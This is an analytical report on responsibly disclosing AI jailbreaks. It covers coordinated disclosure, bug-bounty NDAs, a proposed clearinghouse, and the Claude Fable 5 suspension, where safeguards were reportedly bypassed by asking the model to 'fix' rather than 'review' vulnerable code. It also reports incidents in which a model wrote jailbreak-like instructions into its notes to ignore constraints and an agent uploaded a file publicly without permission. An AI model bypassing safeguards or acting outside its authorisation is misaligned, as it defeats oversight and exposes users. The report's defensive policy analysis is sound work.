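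A later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks come earlier and reach more of the possible targets, but did not change their total volume. The effect was greater when people were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers prefer to attack when defenders are busy.

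If publication mainly makes attacks happen sooner, a short delay can prevent most of the harm. As an invented example, suppose 100 people will eventually try a certain jailbreak, two a day without publicity or ten a day with it, and the developer needs four days to block it. If a researcher publishes at once, 40 people succeed before the fix, compared with eight if the researcher waits four days. If the developer never fixes the jailbreak, all 100 eventually succeed either way, and waiting only delays this. Publicity might also attract people who would never have tried.

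### How far jailbreaks resemble software flaws

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that software is an unusually good case for openness. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it reaches users over the internet.

Publishing flaws works much less well for physical locks. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He wrote that there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe attribute the dispute partly to a clash of cultures, because Blaze came from a field in which publication usually leads to a repair.

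They think much AI research is closer to the locks. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will help misuse more than it prevents it in a significant fraction of cases, and that this will happen more often than in computer security.

This conclusion carries over only partly to safeguard reports. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing in 2020 about research such as text generators, where the weakness lies in society, whereas a jailbreak exploits a weakness in a product. The developer of a hosted model controls every copy of it and can respond much faster than the owners of a million locks. But a patch for a jailbreak is rarely as complete as a software patch, as the surviving variants in Birch's log show. Jailbreaks therefore fall somewhere between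 software flaws and weaknesses in society, and the argument for openness is stronger when a better fix is available.

They also warn that knowledge meant for defense can sometimes improve an attack, which applies more directly here. In 2019 researchers built Grover, a system that could write fake news and detect it. When they filtered Grover's articles through the detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of a developer's classifier, or just its scores, could select prompts in the same way.

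Shevlane and Dafoe also consider which attackers gain most from a publication. The most skilled would have found the knowledge anyway, and the least skilled can't use it, so the people in between benefit most. The size of this middle group depends on what the author publishes. A working prompt helps almost anyone who can paste text, an explanation of the mechanism helps people who can write jailbreaks but hadn't thought of that one, and an attack success rate gives neither group anything to use.

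### Four questions for each item

Instead of deciding whether to be open in general, the writer of a safeguard report can ask four questions about each item:

1. What could an attacker do with it that they couldn't do before?
2. What could a defender do with it? Defenders include buyers, regulators and other developers.
3. Does a fix exist, and how long would it take to reach everyone?
4. Who knows it already, or could easily find out?

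| Item | Attacker's gain | Defender's gain | Fix | Already known? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | A hint about which model to try | Can compare models and versions | Not needed before publication | Attackers can measure it | Publish |
| Time-to-break | An idea of whether to bother | Can judge how much delay the safeguards add | Not needed before publication | Often only to the testers | Publish |
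| Bypass class | A direction to search in | Can test other models for it | Often partial | Usually | Publish if known; delay if new |
| Classifier's blind spot | A way past one layer for many requests | Little, unless they run a similar classifier | Days to months | Often only to the testers | Withhold until fixed; tell affected developers |
| Working prompt | Immediate use | Only developers and a few testers need it | Usually quick, for that prompt | Varies | Don't publish; send to affected developers |

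Publishing the two measurements is an easy decision. A figure of 310 hours might encourage a determined team, but it would discourage many others, and nobody can turn it into a jailbreak. The most sensitive detail is the model's name. AISI, for example, didn't name the model that its expert broke in 10 minutes. That probably kept a few people from attacking the model, but it also gave its customers no reason to switch to another. The expert used a vulnerability that was already public, so attackers had less to learn from the name than customers did.

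It is harder to decide which bypass classes to disclose. Role play and gradual escalation have been in newspapers, so a developer protects nobody by omitting them. But disclosing a class that only three testers know about could help attackers, especially if it works on other companies' models. The developer can first report that one new class is unfixed, with its domain and severity, and add the name and mechanism after other developers have had time to respond.

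The case for delay is clearest when a classifier has a blind spot. Suppose Birch's input classifier ignores text inside a certain kind of file. Publishing the flaw before the developer fixes it would give every reader who wants to do harm a way past one layer, while a hospital that uses the model could do almost nothing with the information. After the fix, publishing it would no longer put Birch at risk and would be useful to any developer with a similar classifier. Anthropic did roughly this with the false claims of human review, describing the trick publicly after fixing the vulnerability.

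Working prompts almost never belong in a public report. Even when a prompt has already spread widely, readers can learn everything they need from the class of attack, its mechanism and its success rate.

When the answers conflict, the level of caution should depend on the possible harm. A flaw that unlocks tutorial-level hacking needs less secrecy than one that unlocks help with a pathogen. The writer also has to apply the questions to the report as a whole. "Biology", "gradual escalation", "judges messages one at a time" and "two of 12 variants still work" may each be harmless, but together they give an attacker a fairly good research plan.

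Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same risky material, and suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to make. Writers can use the same question to avoid excessive caution. A single developer that leaves out its success rates does little damage, but if every developer did so, nobody could compare safeguards.

### Who sees what, and when

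Writers can release a report in several versions, each with the detail its readers need. The public needs the measurements, along with the severity and status of known weaknesses. Vetted researchers also need the mechanisms and test methods to check the results. Affected developers need the working prompts because they have to reproduce the fault to repair it. A government body also needs the prompts if it has to verify a serious claim itself.

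FAR.AI's leaderboard is a good example of tiered release. Its public report gives the models, the domains, the number of universal jailbreaks and the estimated costs. It describes many of the 67 building blocks in general terms. A chart shows which ones the expert preferred and how much each one helped, but it labels them by number, so readers don't learn which ones work best. FAR.AI also printed two shortened examples of harmful answers without the jailbreaks that produced them, and gave the full transcripts only to the affected companies.

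The developers saw an unredacted report before publication. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, other developers and established security researchers can now request it by submitting a form with their name, organisation and intended use.

These choices fit the four questions well, but the report leaves out details that readers need to judge them. It doesn't give the date developers received their copy. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July and launched the leaderboard on 29 July, so Grok's developer had at most 16 days to respond. The report also doesn't record whether any developer fixed anything in that time. Nor does it define "established", which matters because some people who find jailbreaks are hobbyists with no institution to put on a form.

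Every extra reader also makes a leak more likely. If 50 people receive a working jailbreak and each independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (0.99)^50, or about 39 percent. The 1 percent is invented, but the calculation shows why the most detailed version should go only to people who have to act on it. Vetted researchers who want to check a success rate can usually do so with the mechanism and the scores, without the working jailbreak.

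Delay can be combined with these tiers. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the affected developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the older custom in cybersecurity as an embargo of a few months, during which researchers could still tell other affected parties privately.

A few months is often more than enough for the developer of a hosted model to block one jailbreak, but not to fix the whole class of jailbreaks it belongs to. A sensible agreement would therefore let the finder publish the jailbreak's existence and severity soon after the block, and its mechanism once variants stop working. The agreement should also set a final date after which the finder can describe at least the class, even if the developer hasn't fixed it. Without that date, the developer can keep a weakness secret indefinitely by not fixing it.

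### Agreements that never expire

Many people who find jailbreaks do so through bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both companies require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who reviewed the programmes in August 2026, Anthropic's agreement covers even resolved jailbreaks unless the company expressly consents to disclosure. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

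Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that an NDA can stop someone from publishing a dangerous jailbreak before it is fixed. They object that these agreements have no end date and may prevent a researcher from telling a second company whose model has the same weakness. In their view, the agreements protect the companies' reputations more than the public. Researchers who refuse to sign have no safe way to report a weapons jailbreak, and some publish on X instead.

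*A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire's follow-up to his earlier model, helps sort out this dispute by separating secrecy meant to stop attackers from secrecy meant to outdo competitors. A ban on publishing a jailbreak prompt that still works clearly serves security. A ban on telling another affected developer makes attacks easier, so only the competitive motive or careless drafting can explain it. A ban on discussing resolved jailbreaks is less clear, because the developer may have blocked one technique while its variants still work. That would justify withholding the mechanism for longer, but not the fact that somebody found a jailbreak and the company took 40 days to block it.

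After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a looser programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model, which anyone can use without an NDA. Researchers can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other affected companies, but they don't get paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programmes to outside pressure, not to the severity of the risk. The security argument for treating biology more strictly is that nobody can patch a pathogen after its release. This supports keeping prompts and answers secret, but doesn't explain why researchers shouldn't warn other developers.

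Google, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws, if they have such programmes at all. Google says fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers users to report problems through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that fixes require such efforts, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

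Google's reason counts somewhat against a fixed deadline. If a repair takes a year, a 90-day embargo will end before the weakness is fixed. But slow repairs make a private reporting channel more necessary, since the dangerous period is longer. The product's own tools don't provide one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found a thumbs-down button that gave no acknowledgement and a legal form that promised no action. Neither had a place to describe a method. SpaceXAI does have an email address for reporting problems with its models. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak there in October 2025, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

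The two critics have a stake in this, because Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. They disclose both facts. Anyone can check the terms of the programmes, but the critics' account of how companies treat reports rests more on personal experience.

One proposal is that NDAs should cover harmful answers and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. The agreements should also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers. A company can improve its own reports before changing its NDAs, because they restrict the researcher. It can still publish how many bounty reports it received, how many it accepted, how severe they were and how long each fix took.

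### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would stand between researchers and developers. It would do four jobs:

- take in reports all year round, after checking who the submitters are
- grade them with one set of rules, with help from outside specialists
- notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo
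- pay and credit the finders, help them publish after the embargo, and release statistics on the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time to fix them for each model

They model it on the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has collected reports of software flaws and coordinated repairs between companies since 1988. Its great advantage is that no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely. For someone writing or judging a safeguard report, the statistics would be the most useful part, because they would be an outside check on a developer's list of known weaknesses.

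Some channels for reporting and sharing AI flaws already exist. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as an early project that depends on developers choosing to take part. The Frontier Model Forum has also arranged for its members to share information about weaknesses, but outsiders don't know how much they do so.

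A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for every leading model, which would make it an obvious target for spies and criminals. It could reduce the danger by deleting prompts once developers have reproduced the fault. An embargo that covers several companies can also be held up by the slowest one. If four developers block a technique within a week and the fifth ignores the message, publishing exposes the fifth company's users, while waiting lets that company stop everyone from publishing. Software coordinators face the same problem, and a publication date announced in advance is probably the least bad answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want participating developers to fund the bounties, so the clearinghouse would need some protection from funders that dislike its grades.

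### Marking what is missing

Even when there are good reasons to withhold something, readers will misjudge the safeguards if they don't know it is missing. A blacked-out paragraph in a government archive at least shows where the gap is and how large. If a safeguard report leaves out an open weakness without marking the omission, readers can't distinguish it from a report where none was found.

The notice should describe the kind of material withheld, the reason, who has seen it, and when the developer will reconsider. For Birch it could read:

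> We have withheld the wording of the technique in entry 1 and the details of the two variants that still work, because we have no complete fix and few people know them. We are also withholding one classifier weakness until we repair it. A government testing body and two outside researchers have read all of this material and agree that the success rates and severity ratings in this report take it into account. On 3 April, we sent the details to the two other developers whose models we believe are affected. We have left out what the classifiers cost to run for commercial reasons. We will review these decisions by 30 September and publish what we can, or explain why we still can't.

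The outside readers matter most here, because a developer could use security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result and the public could not check. Readers who have seen both versions can confirm, without revealing what was withheld, that the public one leaves the right impression. Their statement is more credible if the report names them and the developer could not edit what they wrote.

The notice also separates security reasons for withholding information from commercial ones. Readers should treat them differently, because information withheld for commercial reasons won't be released when the developer fixes a flaw. If an outside tester's NDA keeps results secret, the notice needs to label them separately and name the party that could lift the restriction.

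Even a notice that something has been withheld can reveal too much. If a developer writes that it has withheld an unfixed weakness in its biology input classifier, attackers know where to look. Birch's notice therefore leaves out the domain and the type of classifier. The developer can add both details after fixing the weakness, and can tell affected companies and the government testers immediately.

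Developers who withhold nothing from a report should say so in it. If developers include a notice only when they withhold something, readers can't tell whether a report without one is complete or whether nobody thought to mention the gaps.

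## Whether developers are punished for candid reports

A developer may also want to hide weaknesses because a candid report could bring bad press, lost customers, lawsuits or government action. If it admits to six known bypasses while its competitors admit to none, for example, it may lose business to them. Each of these risks gives it a reason to test less, grade faults leniently or write vaguely.

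### Four possible penalties

A universal jailbreak found in six hours makes a good headline, but journalists can report it only if someone ran the test. A developer that fears bad press is therefore safest not commissioning one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers like to boast that their models withstood outside red-teaming. Accepting that someone has found a universal jailbreak undercuts that claim, so the developer has a motive to classify the jailbreak as something less serious.

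If Birch's developer publishes its 310 hours and Alder's publishes nothing, a hurried customer comparing the two may conclude that only Birch has a problem. Vague wording protects a developer from such comparisons. Customers also dislike false refusals. CyberScoop reported in *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, security workers joked online that it wouldn't do basic defensive tasks. A developer facing both complaints may prefer to call a bypass harmless, because a stricter classifier would annoy even more people.

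Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks because the documents could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. A developer with this fear may not even acknowledge a researcher's report. But a developer that skips a test may still be found negligent, since a court can ask whether a careful developer would have run it. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, and backed away after a public outcry.

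A government can take a developer's product off the market. If officials react to words such as "universal" and "critical", the developer has a strong reason to choose definitions that let it avoid using them. It may also keep outside testers away until after launch, when a bad result can no longer delay the release.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Government action was only a hypothetical penalty until June 2026. The dates below come from Anthropic's announcements and from Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*.

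| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls at 5:21 pm, and by 10 pm Anthropic has switched off both models worldwide |
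| 16 June | Talks in Washington have ended with the controls still in place |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. The model refused to "review the code for security issues" but agreed to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same answers to learn where the flaws are.

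Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy then mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

The next day, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and gave it 90 minutes. The order that followed required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply.

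The new classifier ended the dispute. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users bear part of the penalty because the classifier also causes more false refusals.

### What the government, Anthropic and outsiders said

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration and formerly its AI czar, gave the government's side on X on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks wrote that the administration acted "reluctantly" and that its earlier quarrels with Anthropic had nothing to do with its action.

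In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official went further and blamed the order on the company's "recklessness." Officials also claimed that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full cyber capabilities. Other sources told Fox Business the government had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI.

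Anthropic disputes most of this. On 12 June, it wrote that the government's letter didn't explain the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also pointed out that other models could do the same, and argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. But its own first account was incomplete. It described a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic didn't disclose until 30 June that the model had also written code to exploit one of them.

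Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, read Amazon's paper and believed she was the only outside expert who had. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she calls the behavior ordinary defensive work. She predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix it without making the model worse for defenders. She was about half right, since Anthropic did block the technique, but doing so caused those extra false refusals. Anthropic had given her the paper, and she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

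About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that models like Fable 5 are good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). The letter is useful evidence about what other models can do but weak evidence about Amazon's finding because, as Moussouris notes, her colleagues hadn't read the paper.

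Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. He adds that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Just Security noted in its analysis that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons.

On the technical question, Anthropic has the better published evidence. It named the models that reproduced Amazon's results, so others can check, while the claim about six companies came from unnamed officials who gave no details. We have only the two sides' conflicting accounts of whether Amodei refused to fix the bypass.

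### Why the case is only indirect evidence

The government acted on a finding by another company, whose chief executive passed it on by phone, and not on a candid report by Anthropic. The case therefore shows how officials may react to news of a bypass, which is a related but separate question from whether candour is punished.

Anthropic had disclosed a worse-sounding result three days before the order. According to CNAS, the system card for Fable 5 included AISI's jailbreak, which also worked in long agent tasks. In the published accounts of the dispute, no official cites that disclosure as a reason for the controls.

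Other grievances may explain part of the penalty. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose unless autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance were excluded. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using the models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 was released, after Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of Mythos users. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

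A developer that expects outsiders to find a weakness anyway does better to tell officials first, with its own evidence about severity. A cautious company lawyer might still advise against putting serious bypasses in writing, since Anthropic lost almost three weeks of sales over one that weaker models can match. But secrecy wouldn't have prevented that loss, because outsiders found the bypass within two days of release. Anthropic seems to agree that telling officials early is better, because it has since promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to give it earlier access to new safeguards for testing.

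The clearest sign of customers penalizing a developer also came from the order, not the jailbreak. *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, from the law firm Steptoe, advised readers not to let anything critical depend on a single model. Customers who follow that advice will spread their business among several developers, regardless of how candid each one is.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's next model was released with much less difficulty, despite a worse test result. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI disclosed in its system card that AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI still announced the public release on 7 July, less than a week after Fable 5 returned.

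OpenAI also faced some government pressure. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in June the administration pushed the company to release the model in stages, starting with organisations the government had approved. OpenAI said this wasn't its preferred way to release models. The wider launch followed more testing and meetings with officials, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). A White House official told Axios that the administration hadn't given a "green light", because OpenAI didn't need one.

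Press coverage of the release focused mostly on its delay. Cyprus Mail and Holmberg (2026), *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, both put the delay in the headline. Any loss of customers would be hard to see from outside, because launching a stronger model also attracts new ones.

It is tempting to conclude that officials punish Anthropic and forgive OpenAI, but the two cases differ in too many ways.

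| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reported bypass | One technique, which Anthropic calls minor | Several universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks |
| Who found it | Amazon, an investor in the company | AISI, a government body, in tests before launch |
| Stage of release | Already on sale to the public | Not yet released |
| State of the fix | Disputed, with officials claiming a refusal | OpenAI says it had blocked the specific attacks |
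| Relations with the administration | A lawsuit over a Pentagon blacklisting | No comparable feud |
| Earlier example to learn from | None | The Fable 5 order, a few weeks before |

If technical severity had decided the outcome, GPT-5.6 Sol should have fared worse. Timing, trust and the promise of a fix probably mattered more, but two cases are too few to tell how much each mattered.

OpenAI also disclosed weaknesses in GPT-5.5's safeguards without an obvious penalty. It admitted that AISI had jailbroken the model in six hours and that the fix was unverified, and the government imposed no export controls. The Decoder covered the jailbreak, but below its main story about how well the model could attack networks. The public record therefore contains several candid disclosures with no visible sanction, and one severe sanction that followed an outsider's finding. Developers have some reason to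 be nervous, but less than the Fable 5 case alone suggests.

### When silence gives a developer away

Economic theory suggests that staying silent should carry its own penalty. Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), considered sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it. Buyers who understand this should treat a seller's silence as bad news.

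Suppose four developers know that experts need 300, 100, 50 and 10 hours to break their safeguards. If all four keep quiet, buyers can only assume that each developer's safeguards last the average of 115 hours.

1. The 300-hour developer publishes, because buyers were underestimating it.
2. Buyers now assume that the other three average about 53 hours, so the 100-hour developer publishes too.
3. The assumed average for the last two falls to 30 hours, so the 50-hour developer publishes.
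4. Only the 10-hour developer is still silent, and buyers can tell that its safeguards are the worst.

The argument holds only if buyers pay attention, can verify and compare the figures, and publication doesn't harm the developer. Safeguard reports often meet none of these conditions. For example, ten hours spent attacking a biology classifier isn't the same measurement as ten hours spent attacking a cyber classifier, and a developer may expect publication to lead to an export-control order.

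Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), found a further gap. Outsiders may not know whether a silent company has anything to disclose. Suppose there are 100 developers, half with strong safeguards that last 100 hours and half with weak ones that last 10. Only 50 of them have run a test, 25 from each group. The 25 strong developers that tested publish their results, and the 25 weak ones say nothing. Buyers see 75 silent developers, of which 50 never tested and average 55 hours. The average for all 75 is:

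> (50 × 55 + 25 × 10) / 75 = 40 hours

Buyers therefore assume that a developer's safeguards last 40 hours even when the developer knows they last 10. This hurts developers that really haven't tested, because buyers also rate their safeguards at 40 hours when the true average is 55.

Buyers could detect this tactic if they knew which developers had tested their safeguards. This strengthens the case for a list of every safeguard test, including those with unpublished results. In the example, buyers could then identify the 25 weak developers. Security exceptions need similar care, because developers can also use them to hide bad results.

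Dye assumed that some companies have information and others don't. But AI developers can choose whether to get it, and fear of lawsuits gives them a reason not to test. A list of tests doesn't help if developers don't run any, so buyers and regulators also have to ask for a minimum amount of testing.

### What software flaws cost their makers

Telang and Wattal (2007) measured the financial penalty for software companies in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*. They compared each company's share price after news of a flaw with the price expected from general market movements. Companies lost about 0.6 percent of their value on average, or roughly $0.86 billion, and lost more if the flaw was severe or they had no patch ready.

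Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion before the Fable 5 order, and the same proportion of that value would be about $5.8 billion. That is a large sum, but small compared with the harm the order could do. Herrera and Nolan describe the order as an "existential threat" to the company. Investors in AI companies may also react quite differently from how investors in software companies did two decades ago.

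The study measures how much companies lose on the stock market when a flaw becomes public, but not how much of that loss comes from being candid. To measure the effect of candour, researchers would have to compare flaws that companies announced themselves with similar flaws that outsiders revealed. They would also need to know about flaws that never became public and so caused no stock market loss. Companies lost more when a flaw had no patch, which suggests that a developer loses less if it announces a weakness together with the fix. This gives developers an incentive for coordinated disclosure, but also for keeping quiet about weaknesses they can't fix.

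### Common tests

A poor result reflects less badly on a developer when every developer has to publish results from the same test. If Birch's 310 hours appear beside its competitors' figures, buyers can see that Birch's figure is good, and journalists can write about the industry instead of one company. Common tests therefore work best against bad press and lost customers.

Common tests could also have helped in the Fable 5 dispute. A government laboratory that already had the leading models set up for testing could probably have checked Anthropic's comparison with other models within days. Common tests can't stop a government from treating one company more harshly than another, but they make unequal treatment easier to see. The developers with the weakest safeguards also won't take part unless large customers or the law require it.

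### Severity scales agreed in advance

An agreed severity scale, such as the one Anthropic and other companies began drafting after the order, would let a developer report twenty minor bypasses without alarming anyone. The developer would also know beforehand what response to expect to a serious one.

But in June, officials and Anthropic disagreed about the facts. Officials thought the bypass opened the model's full cyber capabilities, and Anthropic thought it allowed routine repairs. With a scale, they would have argued about the score for capability gain instead, so a scale needs an assessor whom both sides accept before a dispute starts.

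A scale can also create a new reason for lenient grading. If "High" brings a suspension and "Medium" brings nothing, a developer will push hard for "Medium". Developers have less to gain from a slightly lower rating when the responses increase gradually. The trade publication Techzine raised a separate concern that Anthropic could lock competitors into its own rules, and noted that OpenAI was not among the companies drafting them. The later version from the Frontier Model Forum, of which OpenAI is a founding member, partly addresses this concern.

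### Publication by independent bodies

If an outside body publishes results for every developer, no developer has to decide whether to report candidly when others might not. Dye found that firms can withhold bad news when outsiders don't know whether they have any information to disclose. Developers couldn't do that here, because readers would know that the test took place.

The body has to be in place before anyone needs it, because an assessor whom the accused company picks during a crisis will struggle to convince the other side, however good the assessment is. Anthropic asked Moussouris, who had excellent qualifications, to review Amazon's paper, but the choice may have made things worse. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat".

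CAISI, the US government's testing centre, belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the export controls. Developers may hesitate to show their worst failures to colleagues of the officials who can ban their products. But CAISI's favourable test of the new safeguards gave Anthropic support that no private reviewer could have provided. A written rule about which findings CAISI passes to export-control officials, and how severe they must be, would reduce developers' fear while still ensuring that those officials hear about real emergencies.

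### Legal protection for good-faith findings

Researchers and developers need different kinds of protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that developers' existing promises not to pursue security researchers may not cover people who look for jailbreaks. Developers can solve this themselves by extending the promises to include those people.

Developers would need help from lawmakers, who could stop plaintiffs from using a published safeguard test report, by itself, as proof of negligence. US federal courts already have a similar rule that generally stops plaintiffs from using a company's repairs after an accident to prove that it had been negligent, partly because companies might otherwise put off repairs.

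The protection should cover reporting a weakness, but not the harm that the weakness causes. A developer that found a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, published the fact and did nothing for a year should still be held responsible for failing to act. Broad limits on liability, such as those in SB 3444, would remove developers' fear of keeping records, but also much of their reason to fix the problems those records show.

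### Fixed disclosure deadlines

A deadline removes a developer's temptation to delay publication until a quiet week or the end of a funding round. It also makes silence easier to interpret, because outsiders can point to a missed deadline. If all developers have the same deadline, none draws special attention by meeting it.

In September 2026, OpenAI adopted deadlines for disclosing a different kind of incident, in which the model itself misbehaves. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's model used 'jailbreak-like instructions' to ignore constraints* describes a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which models act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or try to evade oversight. OpenAI published six cases from training and testing with the framework. In one, a research model wrote jailbreak-like instructions into its own notes. In another, an agent uploaded a file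 to the public internet without permission so that it would have a source to cite.

These admissions are embarrassing, and a company that makes them on a schedule will find it harder to hide the next one. But Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, pointed out that the process is still internal and voluntary. OpenAI decides what counts as an incident, and it can change the rules. The framework also concerns what models do on their own, so it wouldn't necessarily cover cases where a user gets past the safeguards.

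The deadline for disclosing a bypass of misuse safeguards should run from the day the developer receives the report. Starting it at confirmation would let a slow investigation postpone publication indefinitely. By the deadline, the developer would have to publish at least the bypass's existence, domain and severity, and the date it received the report.

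## Published reports compared, and a sample report

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) and Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9 June 2026) both disclose that government testers got past the safeguards on the companies' newest models. Both companies deserve credit for disclosing this, but both cards lack figures that a reader needs to judge how strong the safeguards are.

The table lists what OpenAI and Anthropic report, mainly about their cyber safeguards. It does not cover Google or xAI, so it supports no conclusion about them.

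| | GPT-5.6 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and attacker | Three worst-case attacks and the kinds of groups behind them, without budgets or hours | Types of task, and an expectation that experts will need several days |
| Version tested | Safeguards changed between rounds of testing | AISI had the launch version; many others attacked an older model with similar safeguards |
| ASR and denominator | 10 percent of tasks for one jailbreak, then 0 after a fix; number of tasks missing | 5 percent of tasks for an automated attacker; number of tasks missing |
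| Time-to-break | Often hours, for universal jailbreaks | A few hours for single answers, about two more days for parts of agent tasks |
| Attack cost | Missing | Missing |
| Open bypass classes | No list, but AISI expects to find similar jailbreaks | No list, but AISI was still extending its jailbreak |
| False refusals | 1.1 percent in biology, for the model without its classifiers | 0.01 to 0.49 percent across 16 policy areas, with no separate cyber figure |
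| Outside testing | AISI and four unnamed firms | AISI, four named firms and one unnamed partner |
| Withheld | An internal report with details that could help attackers | No notice in the robustness section |

### 700,000 hours of searching

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of A100-class GPU time, or about 80 years on a single processor, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. That total measures how hard OpenAI looked, not how hard an attacker would have to work, and a developer could double it by repeating an ineffective search.

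The card doesn't report how many universal jailbreaks the search found or how much computing went into the first. Readers would need both numbers to estimate the attacker's effort. The average would be 100,000 hours per jailbreak if the search found seven, and 1,000 if it found 700.

OpenAI describes the best jailbreak the search produced. It tested the jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model has to reproduce known flaws in open-source software.

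| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, as a baseline for ability | 83.6 percent |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0 percent |
| Jailbreak, with the safeguards as they first stood | 10.0 percent |
| Jailbreak, after OpenAI's fixes | 0 percent |

This is a good way to test a jailbreak. The first two rows show that the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, so the drop to 10 percent must come from the safeguards. Each task can also take hundreds of steps, so the test covers more than single answers.

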